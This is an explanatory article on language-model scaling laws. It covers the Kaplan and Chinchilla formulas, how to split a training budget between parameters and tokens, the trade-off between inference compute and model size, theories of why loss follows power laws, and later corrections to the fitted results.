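# Scaling laws and the trade-off between model size and inference compute

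## Model size, training data and the cost of running a model

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text using a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic. The network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, from millions to more than a trillion. Networks predict better when they are larger or train on more text. Since about 2020, researchers have used fitted formulas called scaling laws to forecast a language model's performance from its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Developers use these formulas to decide how big a model to build before they pay for it.

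Increasing a model's size is only one way to get better answers. A developer can train a small model for longer, or train it on the output of a larger one (distillation). A user can let the small model write out more reasoning or try the same problem several times. The extra training uses computation once, while the extra reasoning and attempts use it for every question. Judging when these methods are worth more than a larger model's additional parameters requires a common unit of computation and a measure of how good a model is.

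### Tokens, parameters and loss

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are usually whole words or parts of words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." A typical tokenizer, the program that splits the text, turns this sentence into seven tokens. The four common words and the full stop are one token each, and the rarer "Leiden" is split into "Lei" and "den". D is the number of tokens a model trains on. Text used twice in training counts twice, although the second pass may help less than new text would.

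"Model size" here means the number of *parameters* (N), which are the model's adjustable numbers. A "70B" model has 70 billion. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens in the text, and then a feed-forward step processes each token separately. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. In the standard layout, N is about 12 × layers × width².

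Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of different shapes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and found that, for a given number of parameters, it mattered little whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, once they had corrected for small differences in parameter count. They could therefore describe a network's size with one number, the parameter count N. They left the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, out of N because the trends were cleaner without them.

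*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Scaling laws usually predict the average loss over text the model has not trained on. The losses of models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable, because the tokenizers split the same text into different tokens.

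*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text and its parameters are adjusted slightly after each batch to reduce the loss. It needs no human labels because the correct next token is already in the text. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular task or behaviour, such as answering questions. According to van Duijn and colleagues, pretraining a large commercial model can take months, while fine-tuning for a new task typically takes minutes to hours.

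### Power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. Where training text was plentiful, the loss L followed a simple formula:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a *power law*, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Multiplying N by a given factor changes the loss by the same proportion at any starting size. For example, doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. The formula gives the following values for a few sizes.

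| Parameters (N) | Loss (L) | log₁₀ N | log₁₀ L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 6 | 0.604 |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 7 | 0.528 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 8 | 0.452 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9 | 0.376 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by a smaller amount (0.65, then 0.54, then 0.45), but lowers its base-10 logarithm by 0.076 every time. The points therefore lie on a straight line with a slope of −0.076 when plotted on log-log axes, where each step along an axis is a multiplication instead of an addition. Researchers can train a few small models, draw the line and extend it to forecast the loss of a model that nobody has built yet. The line is very shallow, and by this formula halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

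Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that their trend must flatten before it reaches zero. Later formulas add a constant for this floor and a separate term for the amount of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the straight line then appears only after one subtracts the floor from the loss. A wrong estimate of the floor therefore gives a wrong slope. Zhao also stresses that such a fit applies to a family of models with comparable architecture, data and training method, and that the slope can change outside that range.

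### What training and running a model cost

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Each of those is one *FLOP* (floating-point operation), the field's unit of computation, so a pass through a network with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

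Training costs three times as much per token. After each prediction the computer has to work backwards through the network to find out how every parameter should change. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, shows where the factor comes from. For every table of parameters, the backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size as the forward one. One finds how the loss depends on the parameters themselves, and the other finds how it depends on the table's input, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. That makes 2N FLOP forward and 4N backward, or 6N per token, and over the whole of training:

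training compute ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, about a ninth as many, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to more training compute, 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

However, Llama 3 8B needs far less *inference compute*, which is the compute that a trained model uses to produce its answers. At about 2N FLOP per token, it needs 16 billion FLOP for each token, against Chinchilla's 140 billion. Since training takes about 6N FLOP per token, a model's total inference compute exceeds its training compute once it has processed about three times as many tokens for its users as it was trained on. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes that the total cost of inference is already comparable to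 the cost of training, and in some cases larger.

*Sparse models*, also called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters, the active parameters, for each token. They perform about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, but all their parameters still have to be stored in memory.

### What the 2N figure leaves out

The figure counts only arithmetic that involves parameters. Attention also compares each new token with the tokens before it, which uses no parameters and takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. For a transformer of typical proportions, How To Scale Your Model puts this extra arithmetic at T/(8D) of the parameter arithmetic, where T is the number of tokens in the text and D, here only, is the model's width. At a width of about 8,000, the extra arithmetic is less than 2% of the parameter arithmetic for a text of 1,000 tokens and equals it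 at about 64,000 tokens.

At a given context length, attention takes up a larger share of the compute in smaller models, because they are narrower. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that, for models of fixed proportions, the attention term relative to 2N is proportional to the context length and inversely proportional to the cube root of N. A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore has a relative attention term about twice as large at the same context length. *DiffuMamba* (2025) reports that attention accounted for about 83% of the arithmetic per token in a transformer of about 1.3 billion parameters reading 65,000 tokens.

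Long prompts reduce the small model's compute advantage. On short texts, a 70-billion-parameter model with a width of 8,192 uses ten times as much compute per token as a 7-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096. With a 100,000-token document in the prompt, it uses only about six times as much, by the same T/8D rule.

Memory traffic is the other omission. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and to compute each token the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter, which takes up about 38 GB. An Apple M4 Max laptop chip reads memory at 400 GB per second, so it produces 10 or 11 tokens a second. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with about eight times the memory speed, produces about 90. At these rates, both chips are well below the limit of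 the arithmetic they can do.

Companies that serve many users avoid much of this problem by *batching*, which means fetching the parameters once and using them for many requests at the same time. In Erdil's simplest model, the time to produce a token is the time needed to fetch the parameters or to do the arithmetic for the whole batch, whichever is longer. On an H100 with 16-bit parameters, the two times are equal at a batch of roughly 300 requests. With smaller batches, the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory, and each token costs more than one would estimate from 2N. Processing a prompt avoids this problem because the model can process all the prompt's tokens in a single parallel step, according to an article in ACM Queue.

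Batching does not reduce the memory each request needs for its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Long answers therefore take more memory as well as more computation. How To Scale Your Model calculates that the cache for one 8,000-token text takes 8 GiB in a mid-sized model with 64 layers, though designers often shrink it by letting parts of the attention step share their stored results.

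### The cost of one answer

With those reservations, the compute behind an answer is the product of three factors:

cost of an answer ≈ cost per token × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

Model size sets the first factor. The second depends on how much the model writes, including any reasoning before the final answer, and the third on how often it tries. Here are three ways of spending the same amount, ignoring the prompt:

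| | FLOP per token | Tokens per attempt | Attempts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model, one answer | 140 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 140 trillion |
| 7B model, one long answer | 14 billion | 10,000 | 1 | 140 trillion |
| 7B model, ten short answers | 14 billion | 1,000 | 10 | 140 trillion |

With the same inference compute, a model one-tenth the size of another can generate ten times as many tokens or make ten times as many attempts. If either lets it get more right answers than the large model gets in a single attempt, the small model makes better use of that compute.

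Attention makes the totals slightly unequal. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) gives the compute needed to generate text with a KV cache. The attention part grows with the square of the answer's length, because each new token attends to all the previous ones. With the widths assumed above, attention adds about 15% to the compute for the 10,000-token answer and less than 2% for either of the others, so ten short attempts take slightly less compute than one long one.

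The two models differ more in how long they take. Erdil finds that the fastest practical speed of a non-sparse model is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size, largely because of communication delays between chips. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, this rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model. At those speeds, the large model generates its 1,000 tokens in about 7 seconds, while the small one needs 25 seconds for its 10,000. If the small model instead makes ten attempts of 1,000 tokens each in parallel, it finishes in 2.5 seconds.

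Prices don't follow FLOP exactly either. Erdil reports that in 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia chips charged 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and 90 cents for Llama 3 70B, a ratio of 4.5 between models whose sizes differ by a factor of almost 9. At those prices, 10,000 tokens from the small model would have cost more than twice as much as 1,000 from the large one. Prices have changed a great deal since, and the fastest service is not the cheapest, but two options that use the same compute can still differ in cost.

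Ten attempts also leave the user with ten answers. The chance that at least one is right (pass@k, for k attempts) matters only if the user has a way to identify the right answer. For a computer program, that may be a set of tests, which takes little compute to run. For an essay or a medical question, it may be a person, or another model whose tokens also count towards the total compute.

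## How loss falls with size and data, and the best split of a training budget

The 2020 power law for size applies when training text is plentiful. Kaplan and colleagues fitted two more laws, one for data and one for compute, and used them to advise developers with bigger training budgets to build much larger models and train them on only a little more text. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind reached a different answer with a formula that treats size and data together. That formula is still widely used to decide how large a model to build for a given training budget.

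### The laws of 2020 and the case for size

To measure the effect of data, Kaplan and colleagues trained a 36-layer model on subsets of a collection of web text and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer improved. The result was another power law:

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

When model size was chosen to give the lowest loss at each compute budget, loss also followed a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

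| Tenfold increase in | Exponent | Loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.84 |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 0.80 |
| Training compute, split in the best way | 0.050 | 0.89 |

Each law holds only while nothing else limits the model. A small model stops improving however much text it is trained on, and a large model trained on too little text overfits, meaning it keeps improving on its training text but not on new text. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid overfitting.

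When compute was the limit, they recommended adding even less data. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is the training compute, and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. Larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so training a big model and stopping early, with the loss still about 10% above its final value, took less compute than training a smaller one to the end.

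The models of the next two years fit this advice. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion. All three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so tokens per parameter fell from 1.7 for GPT-3 to 0.5 for Megatron-Turing.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that if data grows that slowly, their compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than their data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and Gopher's training budget was already close to that.

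### One formula for size and data

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed this formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of text. A/N^α is the added loss from having a finite network, which would remain even with unlimited training. B/D^β is the added loss from finite training, since the model has seen only a sample of the world's text and has taken a limited number of steps to learn from it. Because the terms are added together, increasing N or D reduces only the term that contains it.

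The coefficients in the original paper were off, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Here is what it gives for Gopher and for Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built to test the idea:

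| | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.8172 | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from the data penalty. Chinchilla has a larger size penalty but a lower total loss, because it trained on almost five times as many tokens.

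The exponents are very different from those of 2020 (0.35 for size, against 0.076), mostly because Kaplan and colleagues did not subtract the floor before fitting. With unlimited data, the corrected formula gives a loss of 2.61 at 100 million parameters and 2.17 at 1 billion. The average slope between those sizes on log-log axes is 0.080, close to the 2020 value. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true value.

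Returns diminish quickly even with the larger exponents. Halving the size penalty means multiplying N by 2^(1/0.3478), or about 7.3. From Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, the first halving raises N to about 510 billion and lowers the loss by 0.041. The second raises N to 3.8 trillion and lowers the loss by 0.020. Halving the data penalty takes about 6.7 times as many tokens.

### Deriving the best split

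Training compute is about 6ND, so a fixed budget C fixes the product of size and data. A model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. To find the best size, one can substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula, which leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size penalty falls and the data penalty rises. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to N is zero:

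−αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, the budget is well split when 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. If the left side is larger, the model is too small for its budget, and if the right side is larger, it is too big. Solving for N and then for D gives

N* = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

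D* = (1/G) (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponent for the model size has β, the data exponent, on top. The faster the data penalty shrinks with each extra token, the less new data a growing budget needs, and the more of it can go into parameters.

With the corrected coefficients, N* grows as C^0.513 and D* as C^0.487, and G is 0.1196. For Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, C/6 is 9.8 × 10²². The best model has about 73 billion parameters and trains on 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is very close to Chinchilla's actual size and token count.

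Missing the optimum by a moderate amount costs little. The following table keeps the same budget and changes only the split.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 billion | 5.4 trillion | 294 | 1.993 |
| 37 billion | 2.7 trillion | 74 | 1.979 |
| 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1.974 |
| 146 billion | 670 billion | 4.6 | 1.979 |
| 292 billion | 340 billion | 1.1 | 1.994 |

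If a model is half or twice the best size for its training budget, a well-split budget about 15% smaller would have reached the same loss. At a quarter or four times the best size, about half the budget is wasted. Kaplan and colleagues' equations gave a different optimum but showed a similar tolerance. By their equations, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

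The formula also implies that loss falls slowly as training compute grows. With ten times the compute, the best model has 3.3 times as many parameters and trains on 3.1 times as many tokens, and the loss above the floor falls by about a third. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times the compute, with 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens.

### The Chinchilla experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways rather than relying on the formula alone.

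*Training curves.* They trained a range of model sizes, each for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. Each run gave a curve of loss against compute used. At each of 1,500 compute values, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had trained on by then.

*Fixed budgets.* They trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At every budget, final loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because the smallest models were too small and the largest had seen too little text. They fitted a parabola to the results at each budget to estimate the model size with the lowest loss. This method needs no assumption about how model size and data together determine loss.

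*The formula.* They fitted L(N, D) to the final losses of all these runs and derived the optimum from it, as above.

| Estimate | Exponent for model size | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Formula, original fit | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Formula, corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

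The newer estimates are all close to one half, so size and data should grow at about the same rate. Repeating the fixed-budget method on a different web collection and on computer code gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 for size. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the two recommendations at 10²¹ FLOP. A model of 2.8 billion parameters, about the size they recommended, reached a lower loss than one of 4.74 billion, about the size implied by the 2020 laws. The recommendations differ mainly because the two groups counted parameters and set up their training runs differently, as the next section explains.

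If model size and training data grow in proportion, their ratio stays constant, which is the origin of the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. From the training curves, Hoffmann and colleagues projected 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters, 205 billion for 10 billion, and 21.2 trillion for 1 trillion. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C/120. For a budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, that is 70 billion parameters. The rule minimises loss for a given training budget but does not count the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is why developers often train on far more tokens than it gives.

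For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind tested this at large scale by training Chinchilla, a model at the upper end of that range. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used more than four times as many training tokens, for about the same compute.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
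| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also takes about a quarter as much compute per token to run as Gopher.

The two models differed in more than size and amount of training text. Chinchilla used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) and kept a more precise copy of its parameters. In a test on a model of 680 million parameters, these changes alone clearly lowered the loss, so some of Chinchilla's lead must come from them. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, which was more likely to include some test material. Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench because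 they thought such leakage was less of a problem on those. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, with none trained at sizes in between. The agreement among the smaller runs is stronger evidence for the equal split. The large test shows that the prediction still held, at least roughly, at a budget about 200 times the largest in the fixed-budget runs.

### Why a power law?

None of this explains why the penalties shrink as powers of N and D, or why the exponents are about a third. Kaplan and colleagues called parts of their laws "mysterious", and researchers still disagree about the reasons. The older theories offer explanations based on the data.

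One explanation is geometric. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, and Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, assume that the data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions. A network with more parameters, or more examples, can divide this surface into smaller regions and make a separate prediction in each. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many of them, so the error falls as a power of N, with a smaller exponent for larger d. Sharma and Kaplan predict an exponent of about 4/d. This prediction held on artificial tasks where they could set d themselves, but Bahri and colleagues found a less clear relationship on real image collections. For language, an exponent of 0.35 would imply about 11 or 12 dimensions and one of 0.076 about 53, so the estimated dimension depends heavily on how one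 handles the loss floor.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead assume that predicting text takes a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge, and that the k-th most common piece is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1). If a network learns the most common pieces first and each takes the same number of parameters, a network of size N learns a number of pieces proportional to N. The remaining loss comes from the rarer pieces, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to 1/N^α. The smooth curve is then an average over many sudden jumps, a pattern the team saw in small networks trained on 500 artificial subtasks.

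Their theory also predicts that if a network must be trained on a piece of knowledge some minimum number of times to learn it, the data exponent should be α/(α+1), where α is the size exponent. The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the size exponent. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives 0.348 for size, so the data exponent should be about 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02. The data exponent is also larger than the size exponent in the 2020 laws. At least in its simplest form, the theory does not fit language models well.

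*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the data exponent from measurements of the text. Words far apart are only weakly correlated, and a model needs a lot of text to tell these correlations from chance, so more data lets it use context further back. How much this helps depends on how fast correlations fade with distance and how fast the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by AI, both follow power laws, with exponents of 0.88 and 0.325. The predicted data exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185, where the 2 appears because sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. For Wikipedia articles the prediction is 0.141. The predictions have no adjustable constants, and models that the team trained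 from scratch matched both within the error bars. However, the tests only covered contexts of a few tens of tokens, and it is unclear whether the result carries over to models trained on trillions of tokens.

Power laws in the data may affect the exponents, but loss can follow a power law without them. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next step of random walks on a randomly connected network of about 8,000 points, which has no power laws in it. The loss still fell as a power of both model size and the amount of data. When they trained models on simplified versions of real language, the size exponent changed steadily with the complexity of the text, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5.

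Liu and Gore (2026) make a more radical proposal in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that the loss above the floor falls as 1/D^(1/3) and 1/N^(1/3) for essentially all current transformers, and that better data or a better design changes only the coefficients A and B in the formula above, not the exponents.

Their explanation for the data exponent involves the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. To become nearly certain of the right token, a model has to increase the overall scale of its scores, s. As s grows, the model soon settles the clear cases, and the remaining loss comes from near-ties, whose share is proportional to 1/s. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, and therefore to 1/s². So s grows as the cube root of training time, and the loss falls as one over that cube root. Each training step normally uses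 new text, so the same exponent applies to data.

Liu and Gore argue that one part of the loss is proportional to 1/width, because a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions and the concepts interfere with each other. They argue that another part is proportional to 1/depth, because the layers average out each other's errors. The parameter count N is proportional to depth × width², so if depth and width grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3).

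The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are within two standard errors of one third. Liu and Gore's formula also fits two other families of models, Pythia and Farseer, well. But they left out models with too little training, and the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of widths and depths to show much about the effect of size. A follow-up, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026), reports that the scores inside some of Pythia's attention layers kept growing at about the predicted cube-root rate late in training. The scores in the final output layer did not, which suggests that attention is the bottleneck.

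This is hard to reconcile with Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents of 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore suggest that those values describe an early stage of training, before the model's predictions become sharp, and that the one-third law applies later. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists evidence against universal exponents in other fields, including a study in which different architectures for predicting the forces between atoms had different exponents on the same data. That doesn't refute a claim about language transformers, but it suggests that a different architecture could have better exponents.

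If both exponents are one third, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−1/6) when the budget is split well. A method that lowers the coefficient of this law by 10% would then cut the compute needed for a given loss by almost half at every scale. A method that improved the exponent would save a larger share as the budget grew. The best number of tokens per parameter would be (B/A)³, so the 20-to-1 rule would depend only on the coefficients. Changing B/A by 10%, for example with better data, would change the best number of tokens per parameter by about a third.

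## How reliable the compute-optimal formula is

The best model size grows as C^0.73 under the 2020 rule and about C^0.50 under the 2022 rule, where C is compute. With a thousand times the compute, the best model is 155 times as large under the first rule and 32 times as large under the second. Two papers from 2024 traced the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and trained their small models. Later work also found mistakes in the Chinchilla analysis and showed that forecasts far beyond the measured range are much less certain than they look.

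### Why the 2020 and 2022 advice differed

The embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of N, form a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Their models used this table both to turn input tokens into numbers and to score every possible next token in the output layer. Looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, but scoring uses every entry in the table, so leaving the table out understated the compute as well as the size.

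In a large model the table hardly matters, but in a small one it can hold most of the parameters. Its size is proportional to the model's width, which grows only as the cube root of N if the model keeps its proportions. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted this relationship to the Chinchilla models:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

Here N leaves out the table, as in the 2020 paper.

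| N without the table | Total parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million |
| 10 million | 20 million |
| 100 million | 122 million |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion |

From the first row to the second, N grows tenfold but the whole model grows only 3.5-fold, so a trend measured in N looks too steep. In the very smallest models, almost all the parameters are in the embedding table, and N grows as the cube of the total. Suppose that total size and training tokens both grow as C^0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues found. Then N grows as C^1.5, and compute calculated as 6ND grows as C². N therefore grows as the calculated compute to the power 1.5/2 = 0.75, close to the exponent of 0.73 reported in 2020.

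Pearce and Song also used the corrected Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models across Kaplan and colleagues' size range, and got an exponent of 0.78 when they left out the embedding table. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding table.

Counting was not the only problem. The 0.73 already included a correction for batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between updates of its parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' uncorrected exponent was 0.88. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, came close to that figure with 16 models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and then fixed one thing after another. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages:

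| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, over all budgets tested |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

*Warm-up* is the opening stage of training, in which the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) rises from near zero to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens for every model. By the 20-to-1 rule, a model of 5 million parameters should finish training after 100 million tokens, when that warm-up has barely begun. Small models therefore needed a lot of extra text to get past it. Larger models needed that much text anyway, so as compute increased, the best number of tokens seemed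 to grow slowly and the best model size quickly. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens for each model equal to its number of parameters.

The batch size caused a similar problem. With about 524,000 tokens per update, a small model reaches its best token count after only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. Smaller models did better with smaller batches and a different learning rate.

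Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate over the course of training, but in most of the 2020 runs the schedule was so long that the rate hardly fell. Matching the decay to the length of each run only moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and the set-up that gave 0.50 used no decay. Decay is still worth using because it lowers the loss, but it has little effect on the best split between model size and training data.

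All these errors shrink as models grow, because the output layer becomes a small share of the total and a fixed warm-up takes up less of the training run. They mattered in 2020 because Kaplan and colleagues included so many small models. With the errors fixed, small runs predicted the best model size well. Porian and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of at most 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Its prediction for Chinchilla's compute budget, which was about 23,000 times larger, was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

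### Mistakes in the Chinchilla analysis

The coefficients Hoffmann and colleagues published for their formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while their other two methods gave about 20. To find out why, Besiroglu and colleagues rebuilt the data from a scatter plot in the original paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01.

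A fitting program adjusts the coefficients step by step to reduce the error, and stops when further steps reduce it too little. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over their 400 or so runs instead of adding it up. This made each reduction hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before finding the best coefficients. The early stop also explains the paper's oddly narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish. In print, they also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

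When Besiroglu and colleagues ran the fit until it converged, they got a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. A developer who had used 70 would have built a model about half the best size and, by the corrected formula, wasted about 15% of the training compute. The corrected exponent still has a standard error of about 0.02, and even a small error in an exponent has a large effect over a long extrapolation. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the 80% confidence interval for the best ratio runs from 4 to 40.

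The sizes of the Chinchilla models are also in some doubt. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the parameter counts of 50 models from their published widths and numbers of layers. None matched the count in the original paper, and the difference averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%. A modified calculation, with five tables of parameters in each attention step instead of the usual four, matched 44 of the 50. They fitted the formula to each of the three sets of counts, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20.

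They then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio stayed the same at every compute budget. Random errors mostly made the estimates less certain. The trend changed when the distortion affected small and large models differently. For example, adding or subtracting up to 40 million parameters makes a big difference to a model of 42 million and almost none to one of 15 billion. These changes moved α, the exponent of the size penalty, anywhere from 0.20 to 0.48. When parameters were subtracted, the best number of tokens per parameter fell as compute grew. Leaving out the embedding table has much the same effect, which helps explain why Kaplan and colleagues recommended so little extra data.

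### Why a fitted parabola can miss the minimum

Meta, DeepSeek and many other developers have used Hoffmann and colleagues' second method, which fits a parabola to runs that use equal compute and takes its lowest point as the best model size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, show that the method can give the wrong answer even when the data contain no noise.

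With compute fixed, the Chinchilla formula for the loss above the floor becomes

P e^(−αx) + Q e^(βx)

where x is the natural logarithm of N, and P and Q are constants. The first term is the size penalty and the second is the data penalty. If α and β are equal, the curve is symmetrical about its minimum. A parabola fitted to evenly spaced points around that minimum then has its lowest point in the right place. If β is larger, the loss rises faster on the side where the model is too big and has seen too little text. A parabola has to be equally steep on both sides, so the best-fitting one sits a little towards the shallower side, and its minimum is off by the same amount.

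The size of this shift depends on α, β and the range of model sizes, but not on the compute budget, so every estimate of the best size is wrong by the same factor. The growth exponent is still correct, but the ratio of tokens to parameters is wrong. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the error in the predicted number of tokens is 0.3% if the models range from half to twice the best size, and 5% if they range from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size. With α = 0.46 and β = 0.15, the errors for the same two ranges are 1.7% and 23%.

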